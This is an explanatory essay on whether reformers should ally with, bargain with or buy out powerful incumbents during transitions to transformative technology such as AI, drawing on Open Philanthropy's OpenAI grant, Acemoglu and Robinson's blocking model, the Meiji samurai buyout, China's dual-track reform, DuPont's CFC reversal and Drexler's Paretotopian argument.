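# Alliances between reformers and powerful incumbents during transitions to transformative technology

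## The people involved and the choice they face

An alliance between reformers and incumbents is a lasting exchange of support between people who want to change how a society adopts a new technology and those who already have the power to shape it. Trade unions made bargains of this kind with employers and governments in the twentieth century. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to remake the economy now face a similar choice of whether to work with the companies and officials who control it, organise against them, or keep their distance.

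Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic organisation in San Francisco, faced a small version of this choice when it made a grant to OpenAI in March 2017. It thought AI might change the world and worried about the risks, but it built no AI itself, while OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory founded in 2015, did. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the grant was $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work jointly with another director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that very few organisations were both aiming at transformative AI and leading the research (it named OpenAI and DeepMind), and that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups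 that worked only on reducing risk.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy also granted $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk from outside the leading laboratories (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). In its reasoning for the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy did not discuss the remaining option, a public campaign to constrain the laboratories through voters and legislators.

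Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) treats Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant as the price of the seat. When someone suggested that the funder simply had $30 million to give and nobody else could absorb it, Hoffman pointed to the funder's own statement that the partnership was the main benefit. Participants in a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, disagreed about how much either side had needed the deal. One, who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, recalled that OpenAI's attitude was closer to a friendly invitation than to a sale. This participant said that Karnofsky had kept bringing safety and governance to the leadership's attention, but that one director's influence is hard to establish and OpenAI would almost certainly have gone ahead without the grant. Another replied that such research is a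 gamble in which more money buys more attempts, so the $30 million might have helped OpenAI reach the results that later attracted Microsoft.

If OpenAI hardly needed the money, the grant did little to speed up a technology the funder thought dangerous, but it also gave the funder little bargaining power.

### Reformers, incumbents and what they can do together

A reformer is a person or group that wants to change how a technology develops or how its gains are shared, but cannot do so alone. An incumbent is an actor, such as a government, firm, investor or ruling group, whose present wealth, office or control lets it block or shape the transition. An alliance is an exchange of support between the two that lasts beyond a single transaction. A technology is transformative if it changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

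"Reformer" and "incumbent" describe a position relative to somebody else. In 2017 OpenAI was an incumbent relative to Open Philanthropy, because it had leading researchers and a place at the front of the field, which Open Philanthropy lacked. Next to the large technology companies, it was a newcomer with a reforming mission to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely. Similarly, an AI company today is a reformer when it asks a government for safety rules that bind all its competitors, since only the state can impose them. It is an incumbent to a translator whose work its models take over, or to a citizen who would like a say in what it builds. The labels can also change over time. Ngo notes in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that advocates of AI safety helped found three of the leading laboratories.

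Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote the essay, also applies the word "incumbent" to humanity as a whole. His main subject is the distrust that safety advocates provoke when they accumulate power, but he remarks in passing that people are mostly in the same position, because "we're the incumbents who face displacement by AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do). A minister, a chief executive and a cleaner are then on the same side, and Ngo concludes that it matters less whether officials already worry about AI than whether they are competent enough to respond well once they do. That follows if the threat is the AI itself, but if the threat is a few people who control the AI, there are again at least two sides.

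Arguments about alliances often fail to distinguish four ways of dealing with an incumbent. Joining it means taking a post inside it and accepting its authority. Bargaining with it means giving something on condition of getting something back. Endorsing it means lending it one's good name, with or without a return. Buying it out means paying it to give up its position or its objection, after which it has no further part in the matter. The 2017 grant involved several of these, but not a buyout. Karnofsky joined the board, Hoffman interprets the money and the board seat as a bargain, and Open Philanthropy endorsed OpenAI's leaders by writing publicly that they seemed highly aligned with its own values.

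Each of these can fail in a different way. Managers can overrule an employee who joined to change the firm. An endorser who changes his mind cannot easily recover the reputation he lent. A buyout is a one-time payment that gives the buyer no continuing hold. Of the four, only a bargain that both sides keep renewing is strictly an alliance, though the two sides often trade posts and endorsements in such a bargain.

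### Wright's three strategies

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright described these choices more generally, for people who want to move beyond capitalism. His incumbents are the capitalist class, and his reformers are parties, unions and social movements. Wright (2009), in *Elements of a theory of transformation*, distinguishes three strategies. A ruptural strategy, the revolutionary tradition, means confronting the capitalist class and attacking the state to break existing institutions and build new ones quickly. An interstitial strategy means ignoring the powerful as far as possible and building alternatives in the niches of the existing society, as many anarchists have tried to do, in the hope that these will spread. A symbiotic strategy, which Wright associates with social democracy, means extending popular power in ways that also solve a problem for elites. His example is democracy. Elites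 first saw the pressure for it as a threat, but it eventually made capitalism more stable.

Allying with incumbents is a form of Wright's symbiotic strategy, while independent research on AI risk is closer to his interstitial strategy. Organising against incumbents is harder to place, because most campaigns for regulation want the state to constrain companies and don't want to smash the state. Wright's symbiotic strategy itself relies on popular coalitions centred on the labour movement, and it uses confrontation to close off some of capitalists' alternatives. So a reformer who mobilises the public may still bargain with the powerful, and may already be preparing to do so.

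The argument for this strategy in Wright's *Symbiotic Transformation* (2009) is that gains reformers win by mobilisation alone tend to be lost when the mobilisation fades, whereas gains that also serve some interest of the dominant group are harder to reverse. But a compromise can be an illusion, in which leaders sign a deal that gives their followers almost nothing; a stalemate, in which two sides that are able to hurt each other agree to stop; or real cooperation that leaves both better off.

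Which of these a reformer gets depends a good deal on the reformer's strength. Wright explains why by plotting employers' interests against workers' organised power, which gives a curve shaped like a reversed J. Employers do best when workers are disorganised, and do worse as unions grow and limit their freedom to hire, fire and set wages. Past some threshold their position improves again, because a strong union movement can do things that employers cannot do for themselves. It can hold down wages across a whole economy at full employment, when every firm is tempted to outbid the others for staff. It can also make it harder for firms to poach workers whom a competitor has trained. But employers never do as well with strong unions as they do with disorganised workers, so given a free choice they would still prefer weak unions.

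One of Wright's students asked why capitalists would ever agree, unless they misunderstood their own interests. In *Reading Interrogations #10* (2008), his written replies to a seminar, Wright concedes that they would refuse if the whole curve were open to them. They accept because earlier political struggles have put the left-hand part out of reach. This separates his view from that of theorists who think joint problem-solving with elites can succeed while leaving those elites' power intact. The same replies contain a test for any alliance, based on which group gains power. Wright calls it hegemony when a dominant group satisfies some interests of a weaker one and grows stronger by doing so, and counter-hegemony when the weaker group satisfies some interests of the dominant one and itself gains power, though both may look like a fair exchange when the deal is signed.

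Another student objected that a successful compromise might stabilise the old system and close off anything better. Wright thought that each gain in popular power would make the next one easier when an opportunity came, but he admitted he did not know how to decide between the two views. In his lecture *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2008), he told students that none of the three strategies, including the symbiotic one, was plausible alone and that the real problem was how they interact.

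### Concentration and permutation

Wright's test concerns which side gains power. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) distinguishes two ways a transition can redistribute power. Concentration means that income or influence becomes more unequally distributed. In the extreme case, one person, organisation or nation owns everything. Permutation means that future wealth and influence become less correlated with present wealth and influence. In the extreme case, knowing who is on top today doesn't help predict who will be on top later.

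In this example, four people share 100 units of wealth. The table measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and, with four people, 0.75 when one person has everything. The last column gives the correlation between people's new and present shares.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Gini | Correlation with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.25 | 1 |
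| Concentration only | 49 | 33 | 17 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Permutation only | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97 | 0.72 | −0.77 |

In the second row, the shares become more unequal but everyone keeps their rank. In the third, the ranking is reversed but society is exactly as unequal as before. Ana, the incumbent, gains from pure concentration and has most to fear from permutation, while the opposite is true for Dev. Suppose reformers win Ana's support by guaranteeing that she will never fall below 40. This rules out the last two rows but not the second, in which Dev is left with 1, so a guarantee that protects the powerful from permutation does not protect anyone else from concentration.

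Permutation comes in two forms, which affect Ana differently. In the first, one person wins all 100 units in a lottery, and people hold tickets in proportion to their present wealth. Ana has a 40 per cent chance of winning, so on average she still expects 40, and if she dislikes risk she can try to spread her holdings. In the second, everyone draws a name from an urn and takes that person's place. Each person then expects 25 on average, which is 15 less than Ana has now and 15 more than Dev has. Bostrom and colleagues add that people who favour the poor for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor swapped places with the rich.

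They claim that extreme versions of both changes are more likely during a transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than in ordinary times, though they do not predict that either change will happen. They infer that anyone who dislikes such shifts should value continuity, a path on which neither change is larger than it has to be.

### What sets a transformative transition apart

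Ordinary reform also produces winners and losers, and incumbents who stand to lose often block it. Three things change when the technology is transformative.

The contest over who controls the wealth from a transformative technology could be far larger than the usual disputes over budgets. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that giving every person alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year from 5 per cent of world output would require output to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. At the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, that would take about two hundred years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence, though his estimate is speculative.

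Power can also shift faster than institutions adapt. International norms and agreements take years or decades to negotiate, and existing ones may weaken in the meantime. Incumbents are also at risk. An investor who wants to hedge may be unable to buy shares in the decisive company because it is private, or may find that most of the gain has gone to others by the time the company's importance is obvious. A country that depends on one industry can hardly diversify in a few years. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that most of today's powerful people stand to lose if one small group pulls ahead. In the table's last row, Ana ends up exactly where Carla does, which gives them a reason to cooperate that they would not have in normal politics.

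Finally, the result may be harder to undo than a bad labour law, which a parliament can repeal. 80,000 Hours argues that extreme concentration of power built on AI could last much longer, because large undertakings have so far needed many willing people (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak) and AI workforces might remove that need. People whose labour nobody needs cannot gain much by striking, and uprisings would achieve little against automated armed forces. A government run by AI systems could also keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. This bears on Wright's curve because his unions could reopen a bad bargain as long as employers still needed workers. A reformer whose support is useful only during the transition has no such leverage afterwards.

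The strength of these effects is uncertain, and 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power might stay distributed. AI that improves AI may speed up progress only modestly, so that laggards can catch up. Competition may keep good models in many hands. Voters, journalists and officials, who have their own power to defend, may react in time. If so, reformers would have longer to choose their partners and could more easily renegotiate a bad early bargain.

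## Why incumbents block a new technology, and what changes their minds

Some rulers have kept out technology that would have made their countries richer, even though rulers can collect more tax from a rich country than from a poor one. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) argue that rulers block an innovation when it makes them more likely to lose office, which they call the political replacement effect. They think this matters more than the common explanation, that powerful groups block inventions that would destroy their income. They reason that a group sure of keeping its political power would let the economy grow and then use that power to take a share of the gains. British landowners did not resist industrialisation even though it lowered the value of their land, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to the landowners' secure hold on government.

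### The model

The model has a ruler, a population of citizens and an endless supply of people who could replace the ruler. Everyone's income depends on the level of technology, a term that here covers laws and institutions as well as machines. Adopting an innovation costs nothing and multiplies output by α, which is greater than 1. In each period, events happen in this order:

1. The ruler adopts the innovation or blocks it.
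2. Chance determines how much output the citizens would lose by replacing him.
3. The citizens keep him or replace him.
4. If there is a new ruler, he decides whether to adopt the innovation, and always does.
5. Whoever is now in power collects taxes.

A ruler who loses office gets nothing from then on.

If the ruler has adopted the innovation, the citizens remove him only when the cost of doing so is below zero, meaning that he is so bad that they would be better off without him. If he has blocked it, removing him also gets them the innovation, so they remove him whenever the cost is less than the gain, α − 1. This gives him a reason to adopt, but he also has a reason to block, because the innovation may lower the cost of removing him. The average cost of replacing him is μ if he adopts and γμ if he blocks, where γ is at least 1. So μ measures his advantage over challengers, and γ measures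 how much the innovation would reduce that advantage.

The actual cost can fall anywhere within half a unit of its average, with equal probability. The ruler therefore survives with probability ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks, with both figures capped at 0 and 1. Adoption also multiplies his revenue by α, so he blocks when

½ + γμ − (α − 1) > α(½ + μ).

Suppose an innovation raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and the ruler's advantage is three times as large if he blocks it (γ = 3). He blocks it when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41, and adopts it otherwise. When μ is close to zero, citizens would throw out a ruler who withheld the innovation, so he adopts it to survive. When μ is above ½, nobody can remove him whether or not he adopts, so he adopts for the extra revenue. In between, he blocks because he has an advantage worth protecting and could lose it.

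All of this depends on γ being well above 1. Acemoglu and Robinson give three reasons why a new technology might make a ruler easier to remove. It may enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners, and that group may then spend its money on gaining power. It may change which regions are rebellious after the ruler has stationed his troops to suit the old pattern. And a ruler who has survived for a long time probably suited the old conditions, so he may suit new ones less well.

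In extensions of the model, a ruler is more likely to block a new technology if he has an income from office that does not grow with technology, such as the produce of land worked by serfs, because he has more to lose. A better-educated workforce makes him less likely to block, because it raises the gains from industry. A foreign enemy also makes him less likely to block, since a backward country is easier to invade and he may lose office to the invader instead.

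### A simplified illustration

This example uses invented numbers and covers a single period, although rulers in the model look ahead indefinitely. A ruler's rents, the income he gets from holding office, are 100 under the old technology and 130 under the new one.

| Ruler | Chance of keeping office if he blocks | Chance if he permits | Expected rents if he blocks | Expected rents if he permits | Choice |
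|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly secure | 0.90 | 0.60 | 90 | 78 | Blocks |
| Entrenched | 0.98 | 0.95 | 98 | 123.5 | Permits |
| Closely contested | 0.50 | 0.45 | 50 | 58.5 | Permits |

Reformers could win over the partly secure ruler by promising him a payment if he permits the technology and then loses office. Permitting it costs him 12 on average, and he would lose office 40 per cent of the time, so the payment has to be more than 30. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that this would work, because a ruler who has lost power cannot make anyone keep the promise. Reformers could also make him safer, since he permits the technology once his chance of keeping office afterwards rises above about 0.69. He would also permit it if it were lucrative enough to raise his rents above 150.

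### Nineteenth-century industrialisation

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some countries industrialised early and others did not. The United States is their example of close competition. Land was plentiful and settlers were scarce, so plans for a landed aristocracy, such as Lord Baltimore's manors in Maryland, failed. By the 1820s most northern states let all white men vote, and parties competed for their support. The constitution limited what anyone could gain from holding office. Federal and state governments subsidised railways heavily.

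Britain and, later, Germany had entrenched elites. British landowners conceded the vote in steps, through the Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884, and remained strong in government throughout. Many also had money in trade. The Junkers, the landowners of eastern Prussia, are more instructive because they changed their minds. In the first half of the nineteenth century they opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism, and the Prussian authorities distrusted railways. After the revolutions of 1848 they allied with the industrialists in what became known as the coalition of iron and rye. The constitution of the German Empire gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, enough for its conservatives to stop most national laws they disliked, and from the 1870s the Junkers also won protection for their crops. They tolerated industry once they had this security.

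The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary blocked industry because they feared losing power, and they were strong enough to do it. Russia built one railway line during the thirty-year reign of Nicholas I. His finance minister rejected others because, he said, they would encourage useless travel and a restless spirit. Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway for fear that it would bring revolution. Landowners in both empires also had a large income from feudal labour to protect. Austrian policy changed after the revolution of 1848, and Russian policy after defeat in the Crimean War, when Alexander II built railways and freed the serfs. Industrialisation then brought the kind of unrest the earlier tsars had feared, with strikes in 1902 and 1903 and a revolution in 1905.

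Japan also changed course under foreign pressure. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled until 1868, had banned nearly all overseas trade. After an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan's rulers began to industrialise to defend themselves. To keep control, they left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government and adopted a constitution modelled on Prussia's.

The Ottoman Empire and China fit the model less easily, because their rulers resisted change even though they look highly entrenched. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers were less secure than they seemed. When Sultan Selim III tried to reform the army and the tax system in the 1790s, judges, soldiers and landholders felt threatened, and they deposed him in 1807. China's Manchu dynasty had come to power by conquest and faced constant unrest. Alternatively, these rulers may have been secure only as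 long as nothing changed, which corresponds to a high γ in the model.

This flexibility is a weakness because Acemoglu and Robinson have no measure of a ruler's security that is independent of what he did. They list developing one as a task for future research. Without it, one can always decide afterwards that a ruler who blocked a new technology must have been partly secure. Cases where the same group changed its policy are better evidence, but several things changed at once in those cases too. Russia's rulers learned from defeat in the Crimea that a backward country was in danger from abroad, and the defeat probably also weakened the tsar at home. In the model, either change could have made him adopt industry.

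In the model, reformers can win over an incumbent by reassuring it or by threatening it, but a moderate threat can backfire. In the example with α = 1.1 and γ = 3, a ruler with an advantage of 0.45 adopts the innovation, but he opposes it if reformers reduce his advantage to 0.35.

### When people do not know who will gain

Unlike the rulers in this model, most people who face a large economic change don't know what they stand to lose. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) found in *Resistance to Reform* that a majority may therefore reject a change that would benefit a majority.

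In their example, 40 out of 100 voters work in an industry that will certainly gain from a reform. The other 60 work in an industry that will shrink. Of these, 20 will move to the growing industry and gain, while 40 will lose, but nobody knows in advance who will gain. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2, so the reform benefits 60 voters and produces a net gain. But each of the 60 uncertain voters has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of about 0.067, so all 60 vote no. They are rational and do not mind risk, and they would reject the reform even if they all knew that most people would end up better off.

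Uncertainty can also work the other way and make people vote for a reform that most of them will regret. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this mistake is less lasting than rejecting a good reform. People who adopt a bad reform find out how it affects them and can repeal it, while people who reject a good one never find out what it would have done for them. This leaves a bias towards the status quo.

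The theory would explain an odd pattern in trade policy. Taiwan and South Korea opened their trade in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Each time, an authoritarian government imposed the policy against the wishes of businesses, which later became its firmest defenders. According to Fernandez and Rodrik, business owners could not tell beforehand which firms would do well.

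Ciccone's 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, showed that the bias does not follow even from Fernandez and Rodrik's own model of trade reform. Workers in that model pay part of the cost of changing industry before they learn the full cost. Some would have opposed the reform had they known the full cost, but once they have paid and moved, they want to keep it. So uncertainty can also produce a lasting reform that informed voters would have rejected. Ciccone adds that if all voters are equally ignorant of their own prospects, they approve a reform exactly when its total gains exceed its total losses. The bias therefore depends on who is uncertain. In the example above, it arises because 40 voters know they will win and the other 60 face worse odds than the population as a whole.

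Reformers could solve that problem by promising each eventual loser slightly more than 0.1, so that the 60 uncertain voters would expect to gain. The promise would cost a little over 4 in total, less than the 8 that the 40 certain winners gain between them. So reformers may not have to compensate anyone in full, provided they make the offer before people know whether they will win or lose.

### Buying out the samurai

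The Meiji government, which replaced the shoguns in 1868, bought out Japan's ruling class, the samurai. These hereditary warriors had served regional lords and received annual stipends. After the government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, it had to pay the stipends itself, and they took up as much as half of state revenue, according to Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia of Japanese history. Nakamura, in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, treats ending the stipends as one of the steps that dismantled the feudal system.

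In December 1873 the Japanese government invited samurai with stipends below 100 koku of rice (about 18,000 litres) to exchange them for a lump sum, half in cash and half in government certificates, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*. It extended the offer to all samurai in 1874 and made the exchange compulsory in 1876. *Samurai disestablished* reports that those with 1,000 yen a year or more then received bonds worth only 5 to 7.5 years of their stipend. Those with smaller stipends received more years' worth, up to 14. The bonds paid 5 to 7 per cent interest, so a samurai who received five years' worth at 5 per cent was left with a quarter of his former income. Samurai Archives puts the losses at between 10 and 75 per cent.

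These were poor terms for a buyout, partly because the government had already taken the lords' territories when it made its first offer, and the samurai had little power left to block it. Many could still fight, and Samurai Archives notes that many scholars regard the loss of stipends as the main cause of the samurai rebellions that followed. The new conscript army took several months to put down the largest, in Satsuma in 1877. The bonds probably reduced the number of rebels by giving samurai a reason to want the government that owed them money to survive, but they did not win the consent of the whole class.

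### Growing around the planners

China's reformers in the 1980s left existing privileges in place and let the economy grow around them. Under central planning, the state told producers how much to deliver and at what price, and it allocated the goods to favoured users. The dual-track system kept these quotas and planned prices but let producers sell anything beyond the quota at market prices.

Suppose a factory is entitled to 100 tonnes of steel a year at 500 yuan a tonne, and the market price is 800. The entitlement is worth 30,000 yuan a year. If the government freed all prices at once, the factory would lose this and have reason to fight the reform. Under the dual track it keeps the 30,000 yuan, but every additional tonne costs it 800, so it has a reason to economise on steel. The mill is no worse off, because it delivers the same quota as before and can now sell the rest for more. Lau,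 Qian and Roland (2000), in *Reform without Losers*, therefore saw the dual track as a way to make an economy more efficient without making anyone worse off. It requires a state strong enough to enforce the old quotas, because suppliers would otherwise sell everything on the market.

The protected part of the economy stayed roughly the same size but became less important. The state bought 47.8 million tonnes of grain in 1978 and 50.5 million in 1988, while total production rose from 305 million to 394 million. The planned share of steel fell from 52 per cent in 1981 to 30 per cent in 1990. By the end of 1992, the government had completely freed trade in farm products. Market prices were by then close to official ones, so the old privilege was worth little.

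Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, objects that the system enriched people with access to cheap state goods, who could resell them at market prices. He traces much of China's present wealth inequality to this. His objection doesn't contradict the claim that nobody lost in absolute terms, but it means that the reform won insiders' cooperation by letting them get further ahead.

The method also works best when people don't expect it. *Dual Track Liberalization* shows that people who see the reform coming can shift purchases and sales between periods to profit from it, which may leave others worse off. This problem doesn't arise if the old system fixed quantities as well as prices, as China's did. But few market economies have such quotas, and reformers who want to protect today's incumbents in a future transition would usually have to announce the reform in advance.

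### DuPont and the ozone layer

The American chemical company DuPont first resisted and later helped bring about restrictions on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It was the world's largest CFC maker. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont disputed the science and opposed regulation, though it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont looked for substitutes in those years but largely gave up around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

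In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use in industrial countries by the end of the century. DuPont supported the agreement but still refused to stop production. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, said so in early March 1988 in reply to three senators who had reminded him of the company's promise. On 15 March a panel of scientists led by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over populated northern regions as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether.

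Substitutes made the change affordable, but they don't explain its timing, because DuPont had known of promising compounds since the 1970s. These cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay the difference while CFCs were legal. Regulation could create a market for them, and in 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the rules made them worth producing. As a large company with a strong research department, DuPont could also expect to do better in that market than its smaller competitors. International limits suited it more than another American ban, which would have left foreign producers free to keep making CFCs.

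Profit from substitutes does not fully explain DuPont's behaviour, since the company did not welcome a complete ban in 1987. The scientific findings of March 1988 seem to have changed its managers' minds. The findings may have persuaded them that CFCs were dangerous, or only that stricter rules and lawsuits were now likely, and the sequence of events does not show which. Giving up CFCs was also easier because they brought in only about $600 million a year, roughly 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue.

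### Incumbents who want the technology

The samurai and the favoured users of China's planned economy depended on an old order that reform would end, so reformers could compensate them for its loss or protect what they had. The companies that develop advanced AI, by contrast, profit from the new technology and need no incentive to allow it. Reformers want these companies to accept constraints, such as outside inspection, slower releases or a wider distribution of the profits, and paying incumbents to allow innovation does not secure those constraints.

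Since Acemoglu and Robinson count institutions as a kind of technology, their reasoning still applies to a proposed constraint. A company will ask whether the constraint makes it more likely to lose its position. It may fight a safety rule that binds only itself, because competitors could overtake it, but accept the same rule if everyone has to follow it. DuPont preferred international limits for a similar reason. But DuPont had another product to sell and risked only a small part of its business. A company that makes only advanced AI has much more to lose from a strict limit, and there may be no safer substitute for it to sell.

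Older kinds of payments and guarantees remain relevant to other incumbents, including professions, industries and governments that AI may displace. Their consent would speed up AI adoption, which suits a reformer who wants its benefits soon but not one who thinks the technology is already moving too fast.

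## The case for giving current power-holders a stake

Japan took several years to buy out the samurai, a single class in one country. AI may threaten many professions, industries and governments at about the same time, and reformers could hardly negotiate with each in turn. Some writers therefore propose giving today's power-holders in general a stake in the transition, a share of future gains or control that leaves them better off if it succeeds.

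The argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will make the world enormously richer.
2. A modest share of that wealth would satisfy most of what people want.
3. A fight over the shares could destroy the gains.
4. So powerful actors should prefer a secure share to a fight for a larger one.
5. So a plan that leaves them at least as well off as they are now can win their support.

If this is right, reformers do not need much power of their own. Wright thought employers compromise with workers only after earlier struggles have closed off the options employers prefer. In this case, power-holders would compromise because a fight is not worth the risk, and reformers would mainly have to convince them of that.

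### Drexler's argument

The engineer Eric Drexler (2024) makes a version of this case in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's standard for a "Paretotopian" outcome is slightly looser, requiring that almost everyone be better off than today and almost nobody worse off.

He starts with two actors who divide a fixed quantity of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses. Suppose each has 50 units and the total then grows from 100 to 150. Both can now gain, but if one takes 90 per cent, the other has only 15. If the total grows a thousandfold, an actor who gets 10 per cent has 200 times as much as before. An equal split gives each actor 1,000 times as much, and a 90 per cent share gives 1,800 times as much.

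Drexler thinks the difference between the last two figures will look small from today's perspective. Trying for the larger one would also provoke opposition and perhaps a war. In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler concluded that an actor that allows for this risk should expect to lose by trying to grab everything, and does best to aim for a division the others find reasonably fair.

This reasoning applies only if the growth comes soon enough to affect today's decisions. The world economy usually grows by about 3.5 per cent a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would take two hundred years. Drexler is writing about a future in which AI makes that much growth happen within the period that decision-makers plan for.

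Drexler's plan would leave today's hierarchy of wealth in place. In the talk, he imagined billionaires who stay on top and build starships, while the world's poorest stay at the bottom but own orbital spacecraft. He wanted policies that the American military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires could all accept, and that would also make the rural poor well off.

In 2018 he did not expect officials to discuss a thousandfold expansion seriously. He suggested that researchers start from milder assumptions that officials already found plausible, such as cheap solar power and widespread automation, and draft agreements in unofficial talks. Governments would then have an alternative ready once rapid progress in AI had discredited existing policies. Reformers could do this work without holding any power, but they would have to understand what each of these groups wants and explain the plan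 in terms that group uses.

### When a grab for more would pay

Drexler makes his comparison with diagrams and does not calculate the odds at which a grab would be worth attempting. They are easy to work out for two equal actors, A and B, who will share the enlarged total equally if neither attacks. A considers trying to take 90 per cent of it. If A's utility is logarithmic, as Drexler assumes, each doubling of its resources is worth as much to it as the one before. The table shows A's outcomes in doublings of its current resources.

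| Outcome for A | Resources grow by half | Resources grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful half | 0.58 | 9.97 |
| Successful grab for 90% | 1.43 | 10.81 |
| Failed grab that forfeits all growth | 0 | 0 |
| Failed grab that leaves A with 10% of the enlarged total | −1.74 | 7.64 |

A grab pays if its average result, weighted by the chances of success and failure, is better than the peaceful half. Let *p* be the chance of success and *g* the factor by which resources grow. If a failed grab forfeits all the growth, A ends up where it started, and the grab pays only when

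*p* > log *g* / log 1.8*g*.

The threshold is 41 per cent when resources grow by half and 92 per cent when they grow a thousandfold. In this case Drexler is right that abundance discourages greed. But if failure leaves A with a tenth of the enlarged total, *g* cancels out and the condition becomes

*p* > log 5 / log 9,

or about 73 per cent, however much the economy grows.

With logarithmic utility, raising A's share of the economy from 50 to 90 per cent is always worth 0.85 doublings, so growth does not make this prize smaller. Growth raises what A has to lose only if the fight puts the growth itself at risk. A nuclear war would do that, but a quick coup or a boardroom fight over an AI company might leave the data centres running, and then the winner would take over an economy that is still growing.

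Growth also adds little if the fight would be ruinous anyway. If a failed grab would leave A with a hundredth of what it has today, the threshold is 90 per cent when resources grow by half and 95 per cent when they grow a thousandfold. Fear of ruin is the main deterrent here, as it was between nuclear powers that expected no such growth.

The calculation also assumes that A can count on its half. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that, if it holds back, B will take 90 per cent. If A loses only the growth when a grab fails, the chance of success it needs to justify attacking falls from 92 to 81 per cent for a thousandfold expansion. For a 50 per cent expansion, A should attack whatever its chances, because even failure is better than what it can expect from waiting. Drexler recognises that security matters. He believes that genuinely defensive weapons could keep countries safe from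 richer neighbours, but he leaves most of the case for this to further work.

The odds an actor needs also depend on the share it is offered. Suppose a plan offers an incumbent 80 per cent of a thousandfold larger total, and a failed grab would again forfeit the growth. The incumbent would need a 98 per cent chance of success to justify trying to take 90 per cent. An actor offered 10 per cent would need only a 76 per cent chance to try for the same share. A plan that preserves today's ranking therefore gives those at the top very little reason to gamble. Those lower down have more reason to, although they are also less likely to win.

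Drexler also notes that some desires are satiable, which would make his argument much stronger. If A wants no more than 100 times what it has today, then after a thousandfold expansion even 10 per cent of the total is more than it wants. A is then equally satisfied whether it wins or loses a fight, so even a slight disadvantage to fighting is enough to keep the peace.

Drexler himself doubts that logarithmic utility describes people well over such a range. Someone who consumes $100,000 a year would usually care much more about whether this rises to $200,000 than about whether it rises to $100 million or $200 million, but logarithmic utility treats the two differences as equal. His doubt strengthens his conclusion, because it suggests that people lose interest in further wealth faster than the table implies.

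But Drexler also infers that the value people place on an outcome depends on how much they already have when they consider it. A person who already has $100 million may well fight for another $100 million. He therefore adds that decision-makers have to face the expansion as something close to a single choice. A thousandfold expansion equals about seventeen successive increases of 50 per cent. If actors bargained afresh at each increase, they would face the 41 per cent threshold each time, not the 92 per cent one.

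His example is also about personal consumption. A government that spends its resources on an army cares whether it has more than its rival, and it may want the second $100 million as much as the first if the extra money decides who wins.

### Continuity as insurance

Bostrom and colleagues give another reason for protecting existing positions that does not depend on anyone's ability to start a fight. They try to stay neutral between political views by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change the weight people give to various aims, whatever weight they gave them before. They think continuity is one of the aims that deserve more weight. Continuity means limiting concentration and permutation, and keeping institutions stable enough for people to trade and insure one another while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

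The case for such insurance depends on nobody knowing who will build superintelligence, or when or where, so that everyone risks being on the losing side. Extra wealth matters less to people the more they have, so most would gain from agreeing in advance that the winners will share. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none, even though the average is one life in both cases.

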